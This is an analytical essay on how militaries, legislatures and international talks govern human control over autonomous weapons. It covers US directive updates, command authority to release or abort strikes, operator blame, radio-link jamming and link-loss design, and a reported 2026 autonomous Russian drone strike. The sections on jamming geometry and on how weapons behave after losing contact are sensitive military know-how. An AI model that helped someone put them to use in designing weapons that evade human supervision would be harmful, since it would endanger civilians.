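On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which orders the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, this puts the policy on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline. As of early December no replacement seems to be public, and the January 2023 text remains the best available guide to American policy.

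The order drew opposing complaints about a document that NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes as relatively obscure. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth that a rapid update risked speeding up fielding, shortening testing or limiting commanders' ability to exercise judgment. CSIS wants the definition of a weapon system widened to include the whole chain of software leading to a strike. Human Rights Watch (2023) considered even the existing text an inadequate response to the dangers and said it did not radically change the 2012 policy.

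Congress has passed three laws that require the Pentagon to report on how it applies the directive. The law for fiscal year 2024 requires it to notify the defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and give reasons. The 2025 law requires a yearly report, through 2029, on the autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) explain in *The NDAA* that the 2026 law requires the Pentagon to notify the committees in writing within 30 days of granting a waiver. The notice must be unclassified and give the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. The Pentagon does not have to report again if it extends the waiver, which the three authors consider a loophole worth closing.

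These laws probably matter more because the field is so secretive. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through senior review. But the committees receive information about approvals, though for a waiver it can come up to a month late. None of the three duties concerns a particular attack, so they give Congress no role in stopping one.

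### Two drafts that would go further

The defence bill for fiscal year 2027 was still before Congress in early December 2026, and committees in both chambers had added provisions on autonomous weapons. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the House Armed Services Committee's section would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy and would require procedures that identify the people responsible for authorising, supervising and terminating the use of force. The existing directive has no equally explicit requirement to identify who may terminate an attack.

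The Senate committee's version is much more detailed. As the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) sets out, it would require autonomous weapons to:

- allow supervision by human operators
- include a way to intervene or terminate, and a fail-safe that enables manual control
- give controllers adequate monitoring data
- keep records of the data and logic behind each selection of a target

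This text largely tracks a Democratic bill, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it, so it had support from both parties in June. It would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Armed forces rarely have to explain an attack that almost went wrong, but reviewers could learn a good deal about the weapon from such cases without anyone dying. But the same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and it relies for testing on the office whose budget the Pentagon proposed to cut by two-thirds.

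A strict requirement for human supervision would rule out a munition that searches for targets on its own after losing contact. Much would depend on whether "allow for supervision" means throughout the flight or only when the link works. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the draft also does not address the directive's waiver. It is therefore uncertain whether the deputy secretary could still waive parts of the regime. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress has urged Congress to keep robust safeguards in the final bill.

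Even the Senate version assigns supervision to operators, who belong to the force carrying out the attack. In September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the American forces' scattered drone efforts, and this new headquarters might in principle do some outside checking. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it should begin operating by 1 October 2027. Its approved mission is to build and sustain affordable uncrewed systems quickly with industry and to "deliver persistent combat power", with no mention of monitoring or stopping attacks. Even if those tasks were added, they would fit awkwardly in an organisation whose success depends on fielding drones quickly.

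### Britain, the Netherlands and China

Britain's main rulebook is Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It covers AI throughout defence, including weapons. Each part of the ministry has a senior officer who is accountable for the responsible use of AI there, and teams must assess and manage ethical risks over a system's life. These checks apply to projects and to systems in service, but the publication does not give any of these officers the job of following an individual attack.

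The more important British text for the attack itself is a 2022 policy statement, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*. It requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, and accepts either real-time human supervision or operating limits that people set in advance. A British loitering munition that nobody watches could therefore comply if its limits were tight enough. Britain has ratified Additional Protocol I, so it must also carry out Article 36 reviews. These also apply to autonomous weapons that use no AI and so fall outside the AI rulebook.

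Dutch policy is worded more strongly than American policy but leaves a similar gap. The Dutch government has supported an international ban on autonomous weapons that people cannot keep under meaningful human control, and regulation of the rest. But the two advisory councils whose 2015 report shaped the policy argued that people can exercise this control in a "wider loop", by making informed decisions about the target and the weapon's deployment, even if they cannot stop the attack later. This places the human decision at roughly the same point as the American concept of judgment does, although Dutch officials call it control.

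China has no known public counterpart to Directive 3000.09 or the British rulebook, so outsiders rely mainly on its papers for the UN talks. In 2018 China described the weapons it considered unacceptable by five features, including a lack of human control throughout a mission and no way to stop the weapon once it has started. Critics objected that hardly any real weapon would meet all five, since any off switch would exclude it. In 2022 China described acceptable autonomous weapons as ones that people can suspend at any time.

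Read literally, that last condition requires more during an attack than American, British or Dutch policy does. But China has published no procedure showing who in its armed forces must be able to suspend a weapon, or how anyone would check that they can before the weapon is fielded. The American directive sets a weaker requirement but names offices and lists things to verify. It is hard to say which of the two restrains a force more, because outsiders cannot see whether the Chinese requirement is met.

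### Whether a lawful decision at activation is enough

The British and Dutch policies accept limits set in advance because many governments believe existing law accepts them. On this view, a commander who makes a careful and lawful decision to activate a weapon has met the law's requirements, even if the commander cannot follow the weapon afterwards. The United States is the most prominent defender of a similar position.

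The argument begins with the fact that the law of war addresses people. In its *Law of War Manual*, the Pentagon takes the position that these duties fall on persons, not on the weapons they use. A person decides at activation using the information then available, and several states declared when they ratified Additional Protocol I that courts must judge commanders on the information they had at the time. Armed forces have also long used weapons that nobody can call back, such as artillery shells and some cruise missiles that fly for an hour or more towards targets that may change in the meantime. Article 57 requires *feasible* precautions, and it isn't feasible to cancel an attack by a weapon that cannot receive a command.

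There is also a humanitarian argument against requiring live supervision. According to a 2018 American paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, automated identification and engagement can make strikes more accurate and reduce civilian casualties. If so, such a rule could push a force back to cruder weapons wherever the enemy jams its radios.

The ICRC also holds that users must make their legal assessment at activation. But it doubts that users can foresee enough, so since 2021 it has asked states for new rules. It wants them to ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot adequately predict and autonomous weapons that target people. For all other autonomous weapons, it proposes limits on the types of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and the situations in which forces may use them. It would also require effective human supervision and the ability to intervene and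 deactivate the weapon in time.

The strongest legal support for that last demand is in Article 57, which contains two duties that continue after launch. It requires "constant care" to spare civilians throughout military operations, and it requires an attack to be called off whenever it "becomes apparent" that the attack would be unlawful. If a force chooses weapons that leave no one able to learn this, the second duty has no practical effect, even though the force hasn't formally breached it. Defenders of activation can answer that "becomes apparent" describes what happens when information arrives and does not oblige anyone to provide a means of receiving it. That reading is possible, but it would put attackers in the safest legal position when they don't know what their weapons are doing.

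### The dispute applied to a six-hour search

In a hypothetical case, a commander launches a radar-hunting munition at 6 a.m., with permission to search a valley until noon. Intelligence shows no civilians there. At 10 a.m., a reconnaissance drone on another mission films families driving into the valley to escape fighting elsewhere. Half an hour later, an enemy radar switches on beside their road, and the munition dives at it.

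If the launch is judged as of activation, the test is what the commander could reasonably foresee at six. If the fighting nearby made an exodus likely, the launch was careless and the search should have been shorter or its area smaller. If each hour carried, for illustration, an independent 3 per cent chance of civilians arriving unexpectedly, the risk over six hours would be about 17 per cent. A commander who takes foresight seriously would often have to give up long searches over populated land, which removes much of the reason for buying the munition.

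The difficulty arises when the commander learns about the families at ten o'clock. If the munition can receive a recall order, Article 57 requires the commander to send one, and I doubt either camp would dispute that.

 

If the munition cannot be recalled, the activation argument has an odd result. A commander who knows that the attack has probably become unlawful breaches no duty by letting it continue, because cancelling it is not feasible. A force that bought munitions with a recall function would then have a heavier duty than one that bought cheaper munitions without it. Defenders of the argument can partly answer this objection, because Article 57 also requires feasible precautions in the choice of weapons. A commander who had both kinds available would have to explain using the one without a recall function. This answer does not apply where the force never bought munitions that can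 be recalled.

The same case also raises problems for the ICRC's demand. The munition's sensor detects only radar emissions, so an operator who watched only its feed would have seen a valid target at half past ten. The warning came from a different aircraft. Supervision helps only if the supervisor has information the weapon lacks, and a treaty could require a person at a screen without ensuring that they receive it. A rule requiring constant contact would also let an enemy defeat the weapon by jamming its link. Over an empty stretch of sea, the rule would create that weakness while adding little protection.

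A decision at activation seems enough for a short search in a place where civilians are very unlikely to appear. For a search that lasts hours on land where people move about, it is enough only with a recall function and a source of fresh information, or with limits so tight that the search is hardly long any more. The ICRC's combination of limits and supervision suits the valley better, and the limits contribute more to this than its critics or supporters usually acknowledge.

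### The UN text and the Review Conference

Governments in the UN expert group have tried to find wording that both camps can accept. In 2023 the group agreed by consensus that control over these weapons is needed to uphold the law, and that states should, when necessary, limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of a weapon's operation, and train its operators. People can do all of that before launch. Later drafts used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines the American term, "judgement", with "control", the term that the ICRC and many other participants prefer. Because the phrase says "context-appropriate", a government could argue that a given context calls for no live supervision.

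The definition in the 2026 text also affects control during use. The June draft excluded weapons whose users determine the specific target or group, so any duties of control the text attaches to autonomous weapons would not apply to them. In the case of the scattered tanks, a government could argue that the swarm falls outside the rules because the brigade selected a specific formation at launch, even though the drones then search for single tanks on their own.

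The group's report, adopted on 4 September 2026, went to the convention's Review Conference of 16 to 21 November. In 2023, the UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC had called on states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026. The conference instead provided for work on an instrument until 2028 without deciding its legal status, so the result could be a treaty or an unenforceable political declaration. Løvold attributes the failure to agree on legal rules to Russia and the United States. The convention works by consensus, so either country can block a binding text alone. For now, the duties during an attack still come from existing law, on which the two camps disagree, and from each country's own policy.

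### What Washington and Beijing said in November 2026

In the same month, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, Voice of America reported. No written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

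The United States and China have agreed on more precise wording before. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included this in its written account. That wording refers to one identifiable decision. "Involved in military decisions" could describe an operator who approves each strike, or just as well a commander who launched a munition and could not call it back.

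## Who may release, hold or stop an attack

In an ordinary attack, several people each hold a limited power over the weapon. One may choose the target, another decides whether the pilot can drop the bomb, and others can only stop the attack. American doctrine sets out these powers in detail for air strikes near friendly troops and for air defence. Comparing these two cases with an attack by an autonomous weapon shows which powers disappear and which pass to someone else.

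### How a controller clears an air strike

Senior commanders act first, through rules of engagement that can forbid whole categories of target or weapon. For this they need to know the law and the limits of the mission, but not the particular target. Within those rules, the commander of the troops on the ground chooses the target and the timing. This commander has to know where the troops are and can refuse a strike that would land too close to them.

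A forward air controller then directs the aircraft. The 2014 edition (since revised) of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-09.3*, the American doctrine for close air support, gives this controller authority over the aircraft's manoeuvres and the release of its weapons. A soldier who only marks the target with a laser does not have this authority unless they are also qualified as a controller.

The controller reads the crew a standard briefing that gives the target's description, elevation and location, and the position of friendly troops. The crew reads back the elevation, the location and any restrictions, and they both check that they mean the same target. When the pilot announces the final run, the controller answers "cleared hot" (release), "continue dry" (fly the pass without releasing) or "abort".

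How much the controller must see depends on the type of control:

- Under Type 1, the controller sees both the target and the aircraft, and judges from the flight path whether the attack endangers friendly troops.
- Under Type 2, the controller still clears each attack but may rely on real-time information from somebody else, such as a scout or a drone crew.
- Under Type 3, the controller clears several attacks at once, within limits such as a time window, a boundary and a specific set of targets, and then monitors the engagement.

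Controllers should not use Type 1 control for satellite-guided bombs. These bombs fly to the coordinates they are given, whatever path the aircraft takes, so watching the aircraft tells the controller little about where they will land. The controller needs to know whether the coordinates are right.

The person with authority over an attack may also know less about the scene than the people who need permission. Writing about American and NATO air operations, Major Brady (2020) describes a case based on a real strike in the campaign against Islamic State. An aircrew had found a convoy that was a legitimate target, with no friendly troops within 40 kilometres, but ground personnel hundreds of kilometres away controlled the strike over satellite radio. Brady objects to using close-support procedures when no troops are nearby to protect. The distant controller was unlikely to see the convoy better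 than the crew did, but might have had intelligence that the crew lacked.

More people can stop a strike than can release one. The controller can abort a strike under all three types of control. A joint fires observer, a soldier who finds targets for the controller, cannot clear a strike but may abort one at any time to prevent friendly fire or protect the aircraft.

### Air defence on hold, tight or free

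Air defenders usually have less time, so their commanders decide more in advance. The air-defence doctrine of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff sets out separate authorities for identifying an aircraft or missile, making a unit prepare to attack it, and deciding on the attack. An officer who may order a battery to track an aircraft cannot necessarily order the battery to fire.

This last power, engagement authority, starts with the joint force commander. It normally passes to an area air defence commander, who may delegate it to a region, a sector or a single battery. The level can differ by target. Short-range units may decide for themselves whether to shoot at cruise missiles and drones, while the decision on enemy aircraft normally stays with the sector commander or someone higher. Commanders who delegate identification must make sure the unit can do it in real time.

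The rise of small drones adds to the pressure to delegate. The US Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025), a non-binding advisory, recommends placing air-defence authority at the lowest practical level and describes how a base commander can receive it. Inside the United States, coordinating with civilian agencies can delay the response.

Whoever holds engagement authority must also follow a weapons control status, which commanders set for a particular area and time:

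| Setting | What a unit may fire at | What somebody has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons hold | Nothing, except in self-defence or on a proper order from above | The unit must know that it is under attack, or the superior must know the target |
| Weapons tight (the normal setting) | Targets identified as hostile | The unit must know that the target is hostile |
| Weapons free | Anything not positively identified as friendly | The commander must know that few harmless aircraft are likely to be there |

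The last column is an inference from the rules. Moving from tight to free makes an unidentified aircraft, previously off limits, a permitted target. No setting protects an aircraft that the defenders have wrongly identified as hostile. American Patriot crews made this mistake in 2003 and shot down allied aircraft.

Commanders also choose how closely to supervise a battery. Under centralised control, the battery must ask permission to engage each target. Under decentralised control, a higher headquarters watches and steps in only when necessary, for instance to protect a friendly aircraft. A battery that has lost all contact with headquarters is "autonomous", and its commander takes full responsibility under the existing rules and the last orders received. These three arrangements resemble having a human in, on and out of the loop, except that an "autonomous" battery still has a commander,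 whereas a munition that loses contact has nobody on board who could take over.

The orders "cease fire" and "hold fire" differ in their effect on missiles already in flight. After "cease fire", a unit stops its firing sequence against a target, but missiles in the air may continue and hit it. "Hold fire" is an emergency order that also requires the unit to stop missiles in flight, if technically possible. Autonomous weapons need the same distinction, because an order to launch no more munitions does not stop those already circling.

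### One activation in place of many clearances

Suppose a captain sends a loitering munition to search ten square kilometres for rocket launchers. The decisions that several people make in an air strike are then distributed quite differently:

| Decision | Air strike near friendly troops | Loitering munition |
|---|---|---|
| Which kinds of target to allow | Senior commanders | Senior commanders, then whoever prepares the target profile |
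| Which object to attack | Ground commander | The weapon |
| Whether this is the right object | Controller and aircrew | The weapon, by comparing sensor readings with the profile |
| Whether to release | Controller, for each attack or a group of attacks | Captain, once, at activation |
| Whether to stop | Controller, observer or pilot | Whoever has the authority, if the weapon can receive the command |

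When the weapon is activated, the captain cannot know what the ground commander, the controller and the crew would have learned later, so the captain has to rely on the limits set on the search and on tests of the weapon.

Type 3 control is the closest precedent. There too, one clearance covers a set of targets within an area and a time window, so a defender of autonomous weapons can fairly point out that armed forces already use blanket clearances. But under Type 3 the controller first confirms that the crew has the right targets, whereas the captain gives clearance before the munition has found anything. The Type 3 pilot can also still decline to drop a bomb.

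The target profile also works much like a weapons control status. A munition that attacks only when its readings closely match a known launcher is in effect on "tight". If the match is so loose that most large lorries fit the profile, the munition is closer to "free". An air-defence commander makes this choice openly, but for a munition it may depend on a confidence threshold that an engineer set months earlier.

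The person who notices a mistake could be the operator, an analyst watching another drone's video or a soldier near the target, and may not have the authority to stop the attack. Governments agree that a responsible chain of command must govern these weapons, but *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022) finds that it remains unclear what such a chain looks like when legal duties fall on many people.

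### A doubt that has to go up the chain

Suppose the captain has kept the sole right to abort, and a sergeant watches the munition's video. The munition reports a launcher and starts a twenty-second dive. The sergeant sees a lorry carrying long tubes, but the men beside it seem to be unloading drainpipes. She calls the captain, who is busy on another radio channel. When he answers, he asks whether she is sure. She isn't, so she describes the pipes. He orders her to abort, but the munition has already hit the lorry.

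The display and the radio link worked, and the sergeant recognised a possible error in time, but the attack went ahead because she lacked the authority to stop it. The captain may have had a good reason to keep that authority, such as a report that a launcher in the area was about to fire on a town. But he could act on any such information only if the sergeant's question reached him early enough. If the munition had needed approval before it dived, the same delay would have prevented the attack on the men at the lorry.

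A force could instead let the sergeant abort first and ask afterwards, while only the captain could send the munition back to attack. Close air support already works similarly, in that the observer can abort a strike but cannot clear one. Some mistaken aborts would let a real launcher fire or escape. A mistaken abort does little harm if the munition can climb away and circle again. If it cannot leave its dive safely, the force loses the munition, and if a ship's crew wrongly stops its defensive gun, the crew may lose the ship. The case for letting a junior person stop an attack is therefore strongest when the attack can safely wait.

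### Permission to stop and the duty to stop

American close air support doctrine permits the observer to abort an attack, so the observer can stop it without being disobedient. A duty to abort would go further and make it wrong to let the attack continue. The doctrine comes closer to a duty in making every participant responsible for trying to identify friendly troops, enemies and civilians before anyone releases a weapon.

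Article 57 requires those who "plan or decide upon" an attack to verify the target, but it doesn't say who must call off an unlawful attack. This gap can be dangerous with an autonomous weapon, because a sergeant may think the duty belongs to the captain, while the captain has no reason to act because he hasn't seen what the sergeant saw.

Orders could remove much of this doubt by allowing the operator to stop an attack on any reasonable suspicion and requiring her to stop it when she sees certain things, such as an ambulance or people surrendering. If the orders do neither, the last clear instruction is the captain's decision to activate the weapon, and the attack continues by default. Some operators would stop it anyway and others would ask first, so the captain could not predict what a particular operator would do. An inquiry could later fault the operator for stopping a lawful attack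 without authority, or for watching an unlawful one and doing nothing.

The House committee's draft would at least make the Pentagon identify the people responsible for stopping an attack. Bo and colleagues recommend more broadly that governments determine "who should do what, when and where". In a coalition, several governments have to agree on this, and some may want their own officer to hold a veto.

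### Pressures against stopping

Even an operator who has clear permission to stop an attack may hesitate to do so. If the sergeant stops an attack on a real launcher and its rockets then kill people in a town, everyone will know that she let it escape. If she stops an attack on a lorry full of drainpipes, the men drive away and she may never find out that she was right. An operator who considers only her own career might therefore let doubtful attacks continue.

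Rank makes this worse, because a sergeant who aborts seems to overrule the captain who activated the weapon. A similar problem may have contributed to the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) notes that power relations at the plant may have kept workers from acting on safety concerns, and that managers reportedly saw regulations as empty bureaucracy.

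According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, giving the timing of a strike as "immediate" can lead everyone involved to drop some of their tasks, so controllers should save the word for real emergencies. Praising units for fast attacks may have the same effect.

No one knows how often such pressures would keep the operator of an autonomous weapon from intervening. A force could at least reduce the fear of blame by promising not to punish operators who abort an attack in good faith, even when the target turns out to be genuine. Many airlines have a similar rule for pilots who break off a landing. The promise would be harder to keep in war, where a target that is spared can go on to kill the operator's comrades.

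### Who takes the blame afterwards

Elish, an anthropologist, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The name comes from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the nearest human operator similarly protects the reputation of the technology.

At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level that mattered, so the operators relied on a misleading reading and shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. This made the accident worse, and newspapers blamed human error, but the operators had acted on wrong information from a badly designed control room.

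Elish describes a further mechanism in aviation, where regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If it does so and the pilot then fails, the machine is not at fault under the certification rules, which leaves only the pilot to blame. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France jet over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The confused pilots stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. American news reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors.

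The same could happen to a nominal supervisor of autonomous weapons. If the sergeant had been given an abort button, the log would record that she had twenty seconds to press it and did not, but might omit that the weapon had given her a dozen false warnings that morning or that the captain had told her to stop interrupting.

Elish's cases show that people can blame an operator far more than the operator's control over the machine justifies, though not that operators are innocent. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, its software had failed to recognise her and its automatic braking was off, yet attention soon turned to the safety driver. But the driver may have been streaming a television programme, and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Elish also describes a counterexample, the Therac-25 radiation machine, which gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s.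 People blamed the software and its manufacturer, partly because operators had no way to notice the malfunction. None of the cases involves a weapon, and Elish studies public blame, mainly in the United States, not legal liability.

The main reply is that commanders remain answerable for activating the weapon, whatever happens to the operator. To put this into practice, *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) suggests that a commander approve an "advance control directive". This would fix what the weapon may do, much as a patient's advance care directive settles treatment for a time when the patient can no longer decide. Before approving it, the commander and advisers would study the weapon in simulations, with fast decisions slowed down and slow ones sped up so that people could judge them.

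This places responsibility on someone who had time to think. But Devitt accepts that people deserve blame only if they decided freely, had the necessary knowledge and ability, and could reasonably foresee the result. A captain who activates a weapon without understanding how it will behave may not meet these conditions, and could also become a crumple zone. GIGA (2026), a paper from a research institute in Hamburg, similarly objects that the law holds the commander who authorises the weapon accountable, even though no single commander understands everything that the programmers, manufacturers and other commanders contributed.

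Bo and colleagues point out that a state can be responsible for a breach by any of its agents, even if no court can convict an individual. Someone would therefore still have to answer for many unlawful attacks by autonomous weapons, though it might be a government rather than a person. GIGA's conclusion that existing law cannot assign responsibility at all for such attacks seems too strong. Bo and colleagues also find serious difficulties, however, including disagreement over whether recklessness is enough for a war crime.

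The reply is also weaker for the operator than for the commander. Holding the captain answerable for the activation doesn't settle what the sergeant should have noticed afterwards. The activation order could settle this by stating which errors she should catch and which she can't be expected to see.

### A platoon leader's mistake

*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), an October article for West Point's Modern War Institute, describes a decision made entirely by humans. In August 2009 Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and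 was responsible for it.

Ramos still wants a person to make such decisions in close combat on the ground. He argues that soldiers can judge from context and behaviour whether a child crouching by a road is playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, while a computer only compares patterns. He does not expect more data or computing power to change this. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open sea, where there is less they could misidentify.

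Ramos's story is weak evidence that human approval prevents mistakes, since he had experienced soldiers, radios and air support when he gave his approval. All his sources agreed, so nothing prompted him to refuse. The story is better evidence about responsibility, because Ramos had the authority to refuse and knew the people reporting to him. He was therefore not a crumple zone when he took the blame. The sergeant in the earlier example had neither the authority nor the time to refuse.

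Ramos also thinks the day might have ended differently if software had combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions between them. Its role would resemble that of the observer in close air support, who can object to an attack but not release one.

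## The communication link and what happens when it fails

A sergeant with the authority to stop an attack still needs a communication link to the weapon. The crew of a ship's gun can use a cable a few metres long, but a drone or loitering munition usually depends on radio, which the enemy has good reason to interfere with.

### What the link carries

The weapon sends the operator video or still images and reports its position, its fuel or battery level and, if designed to, which object it has picked as a target. The operator sends approvals, abort orders and changes to the weapon's limits, such as a smaller search area. Engineers call the weapon's transmissions the downlink and the operator's commands the uplink.

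Either the uplink or the downlink can fail while the other works. An uplink alone is still useful if a warning comes from another source, such as the reconnaissance drone in the six-hour search example.

The two directions also need very different capacities. Compressed video might take two million bits per second, while an abort order can fit into a hundred bits. A sender can protect a signal against interference by spreading it across a wide band of frequencies, and the protection is roughly the width of the band divided by the data rate. In a band ten million hertz wide, the video would gain a factor of 5, while an abort order sent at a hundred bits per second would gain a factor of 100,000. The order would take a second to send, but designers could keep the abort channel open through jamming that would block the video.

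### Why contact breaks

A jammer transmits noise on the frequency that a receiver uses. In open terrain the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance, so the jammer's success depends heavily on whether it is closer to the receiver than the operator is. Suppose an operator is 10 kilometres from the drone, and the enemy has placed an equally powerful jammer beside the target. When the drone is a kilometre from the target, the jamming reaches it about 100 times more strongly than the operator's signal. At 100 metres, the ratio is about 10,000. The uplink is therefore most vulnerable just before the strike, when an abort order is most urgent. The video may last longer because its receiver is with the operator, far from the jammer.

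Contact can also break without any action by the enemy. The radio signals that most drones use travel in nearly straight lines, so hills, buildings and the curve of the earth block them. Over flat ground, and with enough power, an antenna two metres high can reach a drone at an altitude of 100 metres from about 47 kilometres away. At an altitude of one metre, the limit is about 10 kilometres, so a weapon that dives at a distant target may lose contact on the way down. Satellites extend the range but add equipment and delay.

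Bandwidth also limits what the link can carry. Fifty drones that each send video at 2 megabits per second need 100 megabits per second in total, on frequencies that both armies are trying to use. A force may have to accept low-resolution images, or video from only a few of the drones.

Some forces choose radio silence because radio detectors can pick up a drone that transmits, and the operator's transmitter can draw artillery fire. In early July, Zakharchenko (2026) reported in *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* that a new autonomous version of Russia's Molniya attack drone might evade early warning from conventional drone detectors. Ukrainian soldiers who had shot some down also found them hard to detect, according to sUAS News' *Ukraine’s Defense Forces Down Russian AI-Equipped “Molniya” Drones for the First Time* (2026).

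But a weapon that never transmits could still carry a receiver, which gives off almost nothing an enemy can detect, and use it to accept a recall order. Leaving out the receiver too saves a little weight and denies the enemy a way to send false commands, but the force can then no longer call the weapon back.

### How jamming pushes forces towards autonomy

The usual first step is to automate only the end of the flight. The operator picks a target on the video, and software keeps the drone pointed at it through the last stretch, where jamming is strongest. Smith's *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update* describes weapons that could navigate on their own, keep operating under jamming and complete a strike, but still needed a person to choose the target. With these weapons, a person has seen the object under attack shortly before the link fails.

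This works only if contact lasts until the target comes into the camera's view. If jamming reaches further out, the operator loses the picture before a target appears. The commander can then call off the attack, send the weapon to fixed coordinates or let it look for a target itself. Fixed coordinates are little use against moving vehicles, so a force that wants to hit them behind heavy jamming has a strong reason to let the weapon search. *Без связи и контроля извне* (2026), published by the state-funded Russian outlet Life.ru, presented a Molniya without a control antenna as part of an effort to make drones more effective and less vulnerable to enemy electronic warfare.

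Supervision tends to disappear where it would be most useful, because armies jam most heavily around the front and around whatever they most want to protect. Those are also places where troops move quickly and set up decoys, civilians flee at short notice and intelligence goes out of date within hours. A link's average reliability can therefore be misleading. If, for example, contact failed on 10 per cent of flights but those flights accounted for half of all mistaken attacks, supervision over the link could prevent at most half of the mistakes.

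Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) points out that the meaning of "appropriate" human judgment in American policy is especially unclear where the enemy interferes with radio signals. It recommends a memorandum that spells out when forces may and may not take humans out of the loop.

### What a weapon can do when it loses contact

Designers first have to decide when a link counts as lost, since most links drop out briefly. One method is a "heartbeat", a short message that the operator's station sends at regular intervals. If the message is due every two seconds and a drone reacts only after five misses, it will fly 300 metres in that time at 30 metres per second. With a much shorter allowance, the drone might break off an attack whenever it passed behind a building.

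Once the weapon treats the link as lost, it can respond in several ways:

| Response | Military cost | Risk to civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Return to the launch area | Jamming is enough to turn back the attack; the weapon needs fuel for the return and may lead the enemy to its crew | Low at the target, but a live warhead has to fly back and land |
| Circle and wait for contact | The weapon burns fuel and is exposed to fire | Low while it waits, but it needs another rule for when the fuel runs low |
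| Disarm, then land or crash | The force loses the weapon and the enemy may recover it | Falling wreckage, and an unexploded warhead if disarming fails |
| Continue to a target that a person chose | Small if the target stays put | People may have arrived since the choice |
| Continue to search for targets | None at first, but nobody can redirect the weapon if friendly troops advance | Highest, because nobody can correct a wrong identification |

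Under a 2012 US Department of Defense rule, a semi-autonomous weapon that lost communications could continue to a target that an operator had already selected, but could not search for another. The department's 2023 directive omits this rule.

Designers can also combine responses. A munition might circle for five minutes and then, if it received no signal, fly to an uninhabited spot and disarm. It might continue over open sea but turn back over a town. One drawback of disarming is that the enemy can recover the munition and study it. Ukrainian investigators learned much of what they know about the autonomous Molniyas from drones that failed to explode.

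All these responses apply only if the weapon had a link to lose. In the two best-known recent cases, the forces involved either left the link out or switched it off on purpose.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 about half a dozen Russian Molniyas, small mass-produced fixed-wing drones, flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. One failed to clear an apartment building on its approach, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48 (The Insider, *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, 2026).

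Ukrainian military officials, drone experts and forensic investigators examined the wreckage of this drone and of others that had struck the city. The New York Times published their findings on 24 August, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) describes them in detail. The investigators believe that an operator programmed each drone to fly to a particular place, such as a petrol station. The drone could use stored images of the terrain to stay on course. Near its destination, software would look for a kind of object it had been trained to recognise, such as a propane tank, and steer the drone towards it.

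Several findings support this account:

- The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator.
- None of the drones in the group transmitted radio signals.
- Each wreck that reporters saw contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer for robotics and machine vision that costs a few hundred dollars.
- Investigators could read unencrypted code which, they said, showed what kinds of target the drones had been trained to attack.

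These findings vary in strength. The missing antennas and the radio silence make a remote pilot very unlikely. They would also fit a drone on a fibre-optic cable, but Meduza mentions no cable, and such a drone would have little need for stored terrain images. The computer is weaker evidence, because the same module could handle navigation or lock on to a target that a person had chosen. Nvidia itself says the module has many uses, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026). The code is the best evidence that the drones chose targets, but the published descriptions of it come from investigators on one side of the war.

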